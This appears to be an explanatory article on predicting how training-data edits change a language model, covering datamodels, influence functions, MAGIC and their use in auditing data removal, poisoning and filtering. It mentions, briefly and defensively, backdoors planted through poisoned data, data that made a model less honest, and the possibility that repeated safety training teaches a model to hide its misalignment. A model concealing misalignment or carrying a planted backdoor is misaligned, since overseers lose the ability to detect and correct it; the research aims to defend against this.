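# Predicting the effect of dataset edits before training, and its use in safety audits of data removal, poisoning and filtering

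## What does it mean to predict the effect of a dataset edit?

A language model gets most of its behaviour from the text its developer trains it on, so changing the text changes the model, sometimes in ways the developer did not intend. A dataset edit removes examples, adds them, rewrites them, or gives some more weight than others. Predicting the effect of an edit means estimating how it would change the trained model's behaviour without doing a full training run. Many of the methods come from training data attribution, a branch of machine learning that estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour.

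*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 case in which a business-skills dataset that Anthropic had used to train its model Claude Opus 4.7 turned out, after release, to have made the model less honest. Anthropic left the training component responsible out of the next version, Opus 4.8. According to the news report *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, that component also covered robustness against adversarial agents. Opus 4.8 was more honest but somewhat less resistant to prompt injection (instructions planted in material that the model reads), and the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* gives the same removal as the likely cause. The two versions differ in more than one component, so comparing them gives only weak evidence of what the removal did. A good forecast would still have helped Anthropic decide whether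 to include the data and, later, whether to remove it.

### How developers train a language model

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model processes a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The usual measure of error, the loss, is low when the model gave that token a high probability.

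A pretrained language model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains it further on prompts paired with example responses, and it learns to imitate the responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. An older approach trains a separate reward model to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model against those scores. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that DPO does without the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, which replaces reinforcement learning with a simple loss much like the one in SFT. Many developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning after DPO.

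Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute published the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, at a cost the paper puts at $2.75 million. Pretraining and its follow-on stages took about 47 of those days, and everything after that took about nine. A developer who retrained the model to measure the effect of an edit to the pretraining data would need the cluster for weeks for each edit.

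### The counterfactual question

Let S be the original dataset, S′ the edited one, and f(S) some measured behaviour of the model that results from training on S. The effect of the edit is f(S′) − f(S). A developer who has trained on S can measure f(S), but f(S′) is a counterfactual, the behaviour the model would have shown if the developer had trained it on S′ instead.

The website Data Counterfactuals pictures this as a grid. For a training set of four items, A, B, C and D, the grid has a row for every possible combination of items and a column for every evaluation. Each cell holds the score on that column's evaluation of a model trained on that row's items. Comparing the row ABCD with the row BCD gives the effect of leaving out A. The items could also be whole collections, such as fiction, science articles and social media posts. Removing the science articles then gives the "no science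 articles" counterfactual.

This toy grid has sixteen rows, counting the empty one, and each further item doubles the number. The effects of removing single examples can also mislead. If A and B are near-copies, removing either may change nothing, even though removing both changes a great deal. Many attribution methods score examples one at a time and add up the scores to get the effect of a group. This assumes additivity, which can easily fail when the group contains duplicates.

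Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) formalize this in *MAGIC* by describing a dataset as a list of weights w, one for each example in a pool. A weight of 0 leaves the example out, 1 includes it normally, and 2 doubles its contribution to the loss. A rewritten example can be represented by including both versions in the pool and moving the weight from the old one to the new. A training procedure A turns the weights into a model, and a measurement φ turns the model into a number, f(w) = φ(A(w)). Predictive data attribution means finding a function f̂ that is fast to compute and closely approximates f(w) for datasets nobody has trained on.

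Randomness in training complicates prediction. The starting parameters and the order of the examples vary, so two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore split a predictor's expected squared error into two parts. The first is the squared gap between the prediction and the average outcome over many runs, which a better method can shrink. The second is the variance of the outcome around that average, which no prediction method can shrink. They also point out that one can remove the variance by fixing the random choices and asking how this particular model would have turned out on other data. That suits an investigator who wants to explain one model's behaviour. A developer who is about to train a new model will get new random choices, and so needs to know the average outcome and the spread.

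The choice of f matters as much as the method. It can be the loss on one sentence or the rate of bad conduct over many prompts. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measure each failure, such as sycophancy, with 200 multiple-choice questions that each have exactly one misaligned option. They sample the model 20 times per question and record how often it picks that option. They call this a proxy for what the model does in open conversation, so even a correct prediction of f can be a poor guide to the behaviour an auditor cares about.

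### Two meanings of "before training"

Researchers use the phrase "before training" for two quite different situations.

In the retrospective case, the developer has already trained a model on S, has perhaps seen it misbehave, and wants to know how a model retrained without some of the data would behave. "Before training" here means before the second run. The investigator has the finished model, possibly with copies saved during training, and knows which behaviour to explain. Datamodels (functions fitted to the results of many training runs) and influence functions (which estimate an example's effect from gradients) mostly address this case.

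The other is prospective. Nobody has trained on the new data yet, and the investigator has only the dataset and the base model. Here "base model" means the model before training on that dataset, even if it has already had some fine-tuning. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines its task as estimating, from a base model and a dataset, how often the model would show an unintended behaviour after training. Chen and colleagues' forecaster instead takes a model, a dataset and a failure mode, and estimates the probability that fine-tuning will raise the failure rate significantly and by more than harmless fine-tuning does.

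The prospective problem is harder in one respect, because investigators have to guess which behaviours an untried dataset might cause. Ye and colleagues note that there are too many possible side effects to check. In the retrospective problem, the trained model has already shown the bad behaviour, such as lying, so investigators know what to look for. A method may pick out the poisoned examples only because it has that information. Good results on retrospective problems are therefore weak evidence of how well a method will do on prospective ones.

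### Reading the data, testing the model, tracing the output

An obvious alternative to prediction is to read the data and remove whatever looks bad. This works when the harm is visible in the text, but readers can miss other effects of training. In a study by Ye and colleagues, machine learning researchers read samples from 64 datasets and tried to identify a behaviour that training would induce. They were right in only 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a frontier language model. The datasets came from an automated search for data with surprising effects, so these figures don't measure success rates on ordinary training data.

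Wang and colleagues report a starker failure, in which fine-tuning the open model Qwen3-14B on text with no apparent connection to Ronald Reagan raised the share of answers naming him as its favourite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%. A keyword filter and a language model reading the data both found nothing. The researchers had already removed any text flagged by keywords, human annotators or language models, so this is limited evidence against those methods. Still, the experiment shows that data can pass such a screen and have a very large effect.

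A developer can also train the model and test it. This is often sensible for a small fine-tuning job. One of Wang and colleagues' runs, for example, took about 42 minutes on a single GPU. The case for prediction gets stronger as runs get longer and the number of candidate edits grows. Chen and colleagues argue that prediction also has a safety benefit, because developers who find a failure after training tend to respond with more safety training. Repeated rounds can overfit the model to the tests that exposed the failure, or even teach it to hide its misalignment. A forecast would let developers change the data before they train a misaligned model.

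The third alternative starts from an output and looks for its source. In the reading-group slides *Data Attribution*, Cherian distinguishes corroborative attribution, such as finding a citation for a claim, from game-theoretic attribution, which divides credit among examples according to fairness axioms, and from predictive attribution. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built a good tool for something close to corroboration, *OLMoTrace*, which searches 4.6 trillion tokens of training data for word-for-word matches with a model's answer and returns them in about 4.5 seconds. They warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer.

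A text can resemble a model's output without having produced it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) gave an 8-billion-parameter model prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:" (the answer is the USA). They retrieved passages for each fact using several methods, including an ordinary keyword search and a gradient-based method of their own. They then trained the model for one more step on each retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. Keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact, but the gradient method was better at finding passages that changed this probability. Many of those passages strengthened the model's general expectations about common names, entities and types of relation without stating the fact. For example,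 a page about another American college could raise the probability of "USA" more than a sentence about Carleton.

One extra training step is a weaker test than retraining without the passage, which was not feasible for the researchers at that scale. They also found that the two kinds of passage overlapped more as models grew and trained on more text, so resemblance may be a better guide for today's much larger models. Resemblance is also of some use in general. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites retraining experiments in which removing or anonymising mentions of an entity held back the learning of facts about it, although removing the passages where two names occur together did not prevent all of the learning.

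### Three audit decisions

Safety audits of training data mainly involve a few recurring decisions, and a wrong prediction has different consequences in each. In the table, a false alarm is a prediction that data has an effect it does not have, and a miss is a prediction that data lacks an effect it does have.

| Decision | Question put to the predictor | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
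| Remove content | If we retrain without these examples, will the unwanted behaviour fall, and what else will change? | The developer pays for retraining and loses useful data, and the behaviour stays | The examples responsible remain, and so does the behaviour |
| Screen for poison | Will training on this data give the model a behaviour that someone has planted, and which examples carry it? | Reviewers spend time on clean data, or the developer discards it | The developer releases a compromised model, possibly with a backdoor that ordinary tests do not trigger |
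| Filter a category | If we drop every example on this subject, will the model lack the dangerous ability, and which harmless abilities will go too? | The model loses legitimate knowledge for no gain in safety | The developer keeps the subject in, and the model acquires the dangerous ability |

Poison means examples that someone has added to the data to give the model a behaviour its developer does not want. A backdoor is a behaviour of this kind that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A fair number of false alarms is usually acceptable in screening, since a person can check what the predictor flags. Errors matter more when filtering a whole category, because one wrong prediction can leave the model without knowledge of an entire subject.

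Adding data can also reduce an unwanted behavior. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces a model's tendency to reject true statements to fine-tuning examples that reject false ones. Removing those examples reduced the tendency, and so did adding examples in which the model accepts true statements. A predictor that can only score deletions could not estimate the effect of those additions.

Several groups have proposed such uses. Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, a report on the technique's likely adoption, suggest using attribution to find the data behind biased, false or toxic outputs and to improve filtering. They also propose that governments could give qualified outside auditors the right to run attribution queries on a company's model, so that the auditors would not have to examine the entire dataset. They are much more doubtful that companies would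 want this. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, list attacks and defences among the field's main applications. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) gives poisoned examples as one reason for wanting to predict counterfactuals.

Ye and colleagues hope for monitors that flag unsafe side effects of training data before a model is released. Chen and colleagues suggest using forecasts to curate data and to help third parties audit AI companies' training pipelines, including under rules that would make companies publish their training data but not their models' weights. They add that forecasts need to improve before they can reliably guide data curation.

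## How can a predictor be learned from many training runs?

One direct way to learn how a dataset shapes a model is to train many models on different parts of it and look for patterns in the results. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) treat this as an ordinary prediction problem. Each training run supplies one data point, with the list of examples used in the run as the input and a number measured on the finished model as the output. A function fitted to enough of these points can predict the result of a run that nobody has carried out.

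### Fitting a datamodel

A datamodel covers one target input, such as a single test photograph. Building one takes five steps:

1. Draw a random subset of the training set, containing a fixed fraction α of the examples (often half).
2. Train a model from scratch on that subset.
3. Give the model the target input and record a number y that describes its output.
4. Repeat this m times with fresh subsets.
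5. Fit a function that predicts y from which examples were in the subset.

Let z₁ be 1 if the first training example is in the subset and 0 if it isn't, and so on up to z_d for the last. Ilyas and colleagues use a linear function:

g(z) = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θ_d z_d

The weight θ₁ is the amount by which the first example raises the predicted output, whatever else is in the training set. To find the weights, they minimize

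(1/m) · Σ (g(z) − y)² + λ · (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θ_d|)

where the first sum runs over the m training runs. The first term is the average squared error. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, on the expectation that any one output depends on only a few examples. Runs held back from the fitting determine how large λ should be. The penalty matters a great deal: with no penalty, a datamodel fitted to 300,000 runs predicted new subsets worse than one fitted to 10,000 runs with a well-chosen λ.

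The function's only input is which examples are in the subset, not what they contain. It therefore has no weight for an example that was never in the pool, and cannot predict the effect of adding one. This mostly limits datamodels to the retrospective problem, or to choosing among data the developer has already used in trial runs.

For y, the researchers chose the margin, which is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class. A positive margin means a correct answer. Recording only "right" or "wrong" would have lost too much information, because more than 30% of the test images were either classified correctly by all the models or misclassified by all of them.

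### The CIFAR-10 experiments

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small image classifiers on random halves of the training set, 1.5 million on random tenths, 750,000 on random fifths and 600,000 on random three-quarters. They could run every model on every test image, so the models trained on subsets of one size gave them datamodels for all 10,000 test images.

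To check the predictions, they drew new subsets, trained 100 models on each and averaged the margins. The correlation between predicted and actual averages was above 0.99. This figure pools all the test images, so it partly reflects that some images are easier than others, but the close linear relation also held within the individual images they plotted. As they added runs, the error fell towards the minimum set by randomness in training. They admit that they have very little justification for expecting a linear function to work this well for neural networks.

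The best α depends on how many training examples share an effect. Suppose the target is a typical photograph of a plane against a blue sky. A subset with three-quarters of the data will always contain plenty of similar planes, so the margin hardly varies and no single plane gets much weight, even if the planes matter a lot as a group. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out most of the group, which reveals its effect. Larger subsets work better for an unusual image that depends on two or three training examples, because small subsets nearly always lack those examples and the fit spreads their effect over many others.

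### Removing the images with the largest weights

Under a linear datamodel, removing a group of examples lowers the output by the sum of their weights, so the most damaging group of a given size is the examples with the largest positive weights. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on 300 random CIFAR-10 test images. For each one, they removed between 10 and 1,280 of the top-weighted training images, retrained 20 models and estimated how many removals it took to push the average margin below zero.

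Removing 200 or 250 training images (the paper gives both figures), at most 0.5% of the training set, was enough to flip the prediction for about half of the test images. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough. The best rival method for choosing images needed more than 600 removals to flip that many. The first estimates were somewhat too low: removing exactly the estimated number flipped only 67% of the test images. Removing 20% more flipped 92%, and the researchers adopted these larger counts.

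They also compared the predicted and actual size of the change for groups chosen in five different ways, including by rival attribution methods. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a dataset of satellite images. However, the groups ranged from 10 to 1,280 images, and large removals tend to have large effects, so a high correlation is easier to achieve across all sizes than at a fixed size. In more reassuring checks, removing images with zero weight changed almost nothing, and removing as many as 10,240 images, a fifth of the training set, gave more scattered results but still a high correlation. The datamodels also predicted the effects of removals for a different network design, with some loss of accuracy, which matters to a developer whose next model will differ from the last.

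### A toy case, and where additivity fails

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has four sources of fine-tuning data, A, B, C and D, and wants to know which of them make the model give false answers. The developer fine-tunes the base model on each of the six possible pairs of sources. The output is the rise in the rate of false answers over the base model, in percentage points.

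| Sources used | Case 1: result | Case 2: result | Case 2: linear prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| A, C | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| A, D | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| B, C | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| B, D | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| C, D | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| B, C, D (not used in fitting) | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| A, B, C, D (not used in fitting) | 12 | 11 | 15 |

In case 1, replacing B with A always adds 5 points, as when the run on B and C is compared with the run on A and C. A and B together give 7 points, so A must be worth 6 and B 1. The same reasoning gives 2 for C and 3 for D. These weights fit all six runs exactly. They predict a rise of 12 points with all four sources and 6 without A, and dropping A does halve the rise.

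In case 2, A and B are near-copies, and they add 6 points whether one or both are present. The best linear fit (least squares, with no penalty and no constant) gives weights of 4, 4, 3 and 4. Dropping A from the full set leaves the rate at 11, because B is still there, but the fit predicts a drop of 4 points. The fit also overstates the effects of C and D, because their weights absorb part of the error.

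One extra term repairs this:

v = 6z_A + 6z_B − 6z_A z_B + 2z_C + 3z_D

The product z_A z_B equals 1 only when both sources are present, so giving it a negative coefficient cancels the double count. A positive coefficient would describe two sources that have an effect only in combination. Knowing which products to include is difficult. Four sources form six pairs, but the examples in the CIFAR-10 training set form about 1.25 billion, and larger groups add more.

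Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, use a function that is a sum of a few terms, each the product of one simple factor per source. For example, the effect of the near-copies can be written as 6 · [1 − (1 − z_A)(1 − z_B)]. A hundred near-copies would need only a hundred factors, whereas writing out every product would take more than 10³⁰ terms.

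To test this, they designed a task with strong interactions. A small model had to chain together several relations, which were taught by 24 groups of training data, some of them duplicating others. A linear datamodel left 69% of the variation between subsets unexplained after 512 runs and 67% after 1,024. More runs barely helped because the linear form was wrong. One of their own versions left 19% unexplained after 512 runs and 7% after 1,024. It also had about half the linear model's error in predicting the effect of removing every group that taught a needed relation.

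The gap was smaller on more ordinary data. When they fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on facts about sport and music, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variation in held-out runs and a single one of their models explained 67%. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) also reports much lower error from a nonlinear fit than from a linear one. Additivity thus seems to be a tolerable approximation for some datasets and a bad one for others, and a developer can't infer from a good fit on CIFAR-10 that it will work for their own dataset. Duplicated or complementary sources suggest that it may not.

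### The linear datamodeling score

Many attribution methods give each training example a score without fitting anything to repeated runs. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to compare such methods. The evaluator draws random subsets of a fixed size, often half the data, and trains models on each. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the trained models' actual outputs, averaged over many target inputs. It is 1 if the method puts all the subsets in the right order and about 0 if the order is no better than chance. In the toy example, the linear weights score 1 in case 1 but only 0.50 in case 2, even on the six runs used to fit them.

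A high LDS is evidence that the scores track what happens on retraining. But the LDS depends only on order, so it cannot detect errors of scale. Doubling every weight in case 1 leaves the LDS at 1 but raises the predicted benefit of dropping A from 6 points to 12. A developer who needs to know whether a removal will bring a failure rate below some limit has to check the size of the prediction separately.

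Random halves also differ greatly from the edits that auditors consider. Suppose an attacker has planted 100 copies of a poisoned example in a large dataset, and any 10 of them are enough to cause bad behaviour. A random half of the data will contain about 50 copies, and almost never fewer than 30. Every model in the test will therefore misbehave, so the test will provide no information about what happens when all 100 copies are removed. A method could score well by predicting the effects of other, minor differences between the subsets and still miss the poison.

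*Concept-TRAK* (2025), which studies image generators, raises a similar objection. Many attributes in a dataset of faces appear in over half of the pictures, so removing half the data still leaves plenty of examples. What the model generates may then change sharply only after enough of those examples are removed. The CIFAR-10 results show that a predictor that is accurate on random halves of the data can also be accurate on targeted removals, but this has to be tested for each new kind of data and edit.

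Low scores can mislead too. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how randomness in training drags the measured correlation down. If ρ is the correlation with the average output over endless retraining, then averaging only R runs per subset gives

measured correlation = ρ / √(1 + λ/R)

Here λ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between the averages for different subsets, not the penalty from before. Vary and colleagues estimate a typical λ of 3.43 for CIFAR-10. At that value, a perfect method would score about 0.77 with five runs per subset and 0.48 with one. The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation shrinks similarly. For two language tasks, λ was only 0.19 and 0.39, so noise matters much less there. Scores from different experiments are therefore hard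 to compare unless the evaluators correct for noise. Their correction also reproduces the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

### Simulating the course of a run

A datamodel ignores the order of the examples and everything that happens before the end of training. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, instead fit a simulator to the whole course of a run. The user specifies which examples the model will see at each step, and the simulator predicts the loss on a chosen test example after every step. The rule is

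L_t = a · L_{t−1} + b

where L_t is the loss after step t. Each training example has two learned numbers, one multiplicative and one additive. Adding up the multiplicative numbers for the examples in the current batch gives a, and adding up the additive ones gives b.

The multiplication allows for redundancy between training examples. If the loss starts at 100 and two examples each halve it, the final loss is 25. Leaving out either example gives a final loss of 50, an increase of 25. Leaving out both gives 100, an increase of 75, which is more than the sum of the separate effects, 50. The order of the examples can also matter. If one example halves the loss and another subtracts 10, a starting loss of 100 ends at 40 in that order and at 45 in the reverse.

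The researchers fitted the simulator by recording losses during real fine-tuning runs and using regression to find the two numbers for each example. They did 32 runs for each combination of task, language model and fine-tuning method, using 20 for fitting, 2 for tuning the penalty and 10 for testing. On two small reasoning tasks, each run used 64 examples from a pool of 100.

The simulator did best with T0, a 3-billion-parameter model, when fine-tuning changed only a few of the parameters. The rank correlation between predicted and actual final losses was 0.89 on both tasks, compared with 0.79 and 0.54 for a purely additive version. The simulator did worst on a larger task in which fine-tuning changed all the parameters of another model, T5. The correlation there was 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the additive version.

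These correlations are not comparable with the LDS. They measure how well the simulator ranks test examples within one run, while the LDS measures how well a predictor ranks training subsets for one test example. Some test examples are hard whatever the training data, and the simulator starts from each one's true initial loss, so it could rank them fairly well even with a poor estimate of which training examples mattered. The additive version has the same advantage, so the gap between the two versions is better evidence that the multiplicative part models a real effect.

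Simfluence also cannot simulate training on an example that was absent from the earlier runs, and it cannot represent knowledge that needs two examples together. Guu and colleagues give the case of a model that learns from one example that Paris is in France and from another that France is in Europe, and can work out that Paris is in Europe only after learning both. This could matter in a safety audit, since two harmless-looking documents might together supply a dangerous ability, and a simulator that gives each document its own fixed effect would miss it.

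### The cost of repeated training

Training each CIFAR-10 model on half the data took 17 seconds on one GPU. At that rate, 300,000 models take about 1,400 GPU-hours, or roughly a week on a machine with eight GPUs. This is feasible for a research group, but only because the models are tiny.

The same number of runs would be far too expensive for a large language model. If each run on half the data cost half as much as training Olmo 3, 300,000 runs would cost more than $400 billion, and even 1,000 would cost about $1.4 billion. Park and colleagues say that methods needing thousands of trained models are impractical for large models or datasets. Guu and colleagues argue that developers often retrain their models anyway and could learn a simulator from those runs, but they make an exception for pretraining, where a single run may take months.

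A predictor needs fewer training runs if it covers groups of data instead of individual documents. Heidari and colleagues needed hundreds of runs for 24 groups, rather than hundreds of thousands. At 42 minutes per run, as in Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning job, 300 runs would take about 210 GPU-hours. A datamodel over a few dozen sources is therefore realistic for small fine-tuning jobs. It can show which source to drop, but not which documents within that source are responsible. Some developers save money by training small proxy models instead, but a large model may not react to the data in the same way.

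Another option is to keep the regression but replace the training runs with something that takes less compute. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and learns small adjustments to its internal activity, each of which imitates the effect of training on one subset. It then uses these simulated effects to estimate the effect of each example, much as a datamodel does. On pretraining data for models of 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, it beat every method it was compared with, but its LDS was only 0.16 to 0.18, so imitated runs are a poor substitute for real ones so far. TRAK and MAGIC instead use gradients from one or a few real training runs to estimate the results of other runs.

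## How can gradients replace most of the retraining?

At every training step, the algorithm computes a gradient, which measures, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. It then moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Gradients therefore contain information about how each example affects the model. Most methods that use them for prediction build on the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to modern machine learning.

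### Deriving the influence function

Let θ now stand for the parameters of the model itself, not the weights of a datamodel, and let L(z, θ) be the loss on a training example z. Training looks for the θ that minimizes the average loss over n examples:

R(θ) = (1/n) · Σ L(z_i, θ)

Call this best value θ̂. The derivation asks how θ̂ would move if one example z counted slightly more.

1. Give z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes R(θ) + ε · L(z, θ).
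2. The gradient of a smooth function is zero at its minimum. At the new minimum, the gradient of R plus ε times the gradient of L(z, θ) must therefore be zero.
3. The gradient of R was zero at the old minimum. After a small move Δ, it is about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that records how sharply R curves in each direction.
4. Write g_z for the gradient of L(z, θ) at θ̂. Then HΔ + ε · g_z ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ g_z.
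5. Removing z takes away its share of the average, so ε = −1/n and Δ ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ g_z.

Suppose φ measures some behaviour of the model, and g_φ is its gradient with respect to the parameters. Then

estimated effect of removing z on φ = (1/n) · g_φᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

The gradient g_z measures how strongly the example pulls on the parameters, and is usually large for examples that the model fits badly. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ converts that pull into a change in the parameters, which is small in directions where the rest of the data tightly constrains them. The gradient g_φ then picks out the part of the change that affects the behaviour.

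The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the edit is small enough that the curvature hardly changes. It also assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction at that minimum (local convexity), because otherwise H has no usable inverse.

### Why groups are harder than single examples

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, trained to minimize half the squared distance to the values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30. The best θ is their mean, 10. The gradient for a value x is θ − x and the Hessian is 1. For the value 30 the gradient is −20, so the estimated effect of removing it is −20/5 = −4. The other four values have a mean of 5, so the true change is −5.

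| Values removed | True change in the mean | Influence estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| 30 | −5 | −4 |
| 8 and 30 | −6 | −3.6 |

The estimate for the pair is the sum of the separate estimates, and it misses 40% of the true change. One reason is that the formula still divides by 5, although only three values remain. Dividing the pair's combined gradient, −18, by 3 gives the correct −6. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) analyses this correction, which uses the Hessian of the remaining data. It is exact for quadratic losses like this one, but it needs a new inverse Hessian for every group.

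Even the exact effects of the single removals don't add up to the effect of removing both values. Removing 8 raises the mean by 0.5 and removing 30 lowers it by 5, which sum to −4.5, but removing both lowers the mean by 6. While 30 is present, 8 is below the mean, so removing it raises the mean. Once 30 is gone, the mean is 5, and removing 8 lowers it to 4.

Replacing a value can be easier to predict than removing it. Koh and Liang estimate the effect of a rewritten example from the difference between its new and old gradients. The estimate for changing 30 to 10 is −4, which is exact because there are still five values.

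The formula ranks groups well on simple models. Koh and colleagues fitted logistic regressions, which satisfy the convexity assumption, to five datasets. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data, and many made up of similar examples. The rank correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.89 to 0.99, although the estimates were usually too small, as in the toy example. They constructed counterexamples in which this pattern fails.

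The estimated effects of a group's examples can sum to nearly zero even when some are large, because positive and negative effects cancel. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) improves the group estimate by splitting the group into clusters with similar estimated effects and adjusting how much each cluster counts. The test used a mathematical stand-in for retraining, so it is only indirect evidence about real removals.

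### Adapting the formula to neural networks

Neural networks violate these assumptions because their loss is not convex and developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters would also have 10¹⁸ entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by using an iterative procedure to find H⁻¹g_φ once per measured behaviour, then multiplying the result by each training example's gradient. To make H invertible, they add a damping term, which acts like a penalty on moving the parameters. On an image classifier with only 2,616 parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 for the 100 most influential examples. EK-FAC, a later version, approximates the Hessian with smaller matrices that are easy to invert, and researchers have used it on a language model with 52 billion parameters.

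*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reinterprets the damped formula. As *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains, for a neural network the formula approximates the effect of slightly adjusting the trained model to fit an example less well, with a penalty for changing its other outputs or its parameters. Retraining without the example is not guaranteed to have the same effect. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice.

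Park and colleagues' TRAK treats the model's output as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values, so that the convex formula can be used on a neural network. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose input features are gradients. A random projection shrinks each gradient to a short list of numbers while roughly preserving the similarities between gradients. TRAK then applies the formula and averages the scores over several trained models.

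Another approach, called unrolling, follows an example's effect through the training steps. In the toy problem, suppose θ starts at 0 and each step adds a tenth of the sum of (value − θ) over the five values. The first step takes θ to 5, or to 2 without the value 30. If training stops there, the true effect of removing 30 is −3. The influence formula applied at θ = 5 gives −25/5 = −5, because it assumes that training has finished. Unrolling gives the right answer, since 30 contributed 0.1 × 30 = 3 to the first step. If training continues, half of that contribution remains after the second step and 30 adds another 2.5, for a total of 4. Over many steps the total settles at 4, the same size as the influence estimate once training has finished.

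*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source attribution library, describes how SOURCE approximates this calculation by dividing the training run into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each. The segments don't have to end at a minimum of the loss and can cover different stages of training, so SOURCE can handle unfinished or multi-stage runs.

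These methods were advances, but their accuracy now looks modest next to MAGIC's. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared each method's predictions with the results of 400 retrained models. MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.98, while SOURCE had 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26, and TrackStar, the gradient method of Chang and colleagues, 0.18.

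### Effects on the spread of outcomes

Removing data can also change how much the outcome varies between random seeds. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose predicting the whole distribution of results. In a small regression problem, removing one data point barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. In an experiment on handwritten digits, they correctly identified examples whose removal would make the runs agree more. A developer who looked only at the average could miss an edit that makes a few runs much worse.

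Mlodozeniec and colleagues also partly defend influence functions. They prove that unrolled estimates approach the influence function in long training runs that settle at a local minimum, even if the loss isn't convex everywhere. They also argue that poor results on removing single examples can reflect noise, since one example in a large dataset shifts the distribution so little that detecting the shift takes many runs.

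### MAGIC

MAGIC carries out the unrolling without approximating any of the steps. In Ilyas and Engstrom's notation, the metagradient is the gradient of f(w), the measured output, with respect to the example weights w. Its entry for example i, m_i, is the rate at which the output changes with that example's weight, including all the consequences for later training steps. Every weight in the original run is 1, so the prediction for another dataset is

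f(w) ≈ f(1, …, 1) + Σ m_i · (w_i − 1)

Removing a group of examples sets their weights to 0, which subtracts the sum of the group's metagradient entries from the predicted output. One metagradient gives a prediction for every possible removal, but only for one output.

An algorithm called REPLAY computes the metagradient by working backwards:

1. Train the model, saving some of its intermediate states.
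2. Compute how the output depends on the final state.
3. Go back one training step. Compute how the output depends on the weight of each example in that step's batch, and add the results to those examples' entries.
4. Compute how the output depends on the state before that step.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 back to the start of the run.

Saving every state would take far too much space. As *GUILD* (2026) explains, REPLAY rebuilds a missing state by rerunning the training steps from the most recent saved one. For a run of T steps, this takes on the order of T · log T extra steps and keeps only about log T states in memory.

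The run must be deterministic, because f(w) has a gradient only if each w leads to a single result, and because the rebuilt states have to match the original ones. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore fix the starting parameters and the order of the data. They remove an example by setting its weight to zero, which leaves the others in their original batches. In a revised version of their paper, Mlodozeniec and colleagues warn that even with a fixed seed, shrinking the dataset changes when later examples appear, and training can then produce a quite different model. MAGIC's prediction applies to one run, so a developer who wanted to predict the average of new runs would have to repeat the calculation for several seeds.

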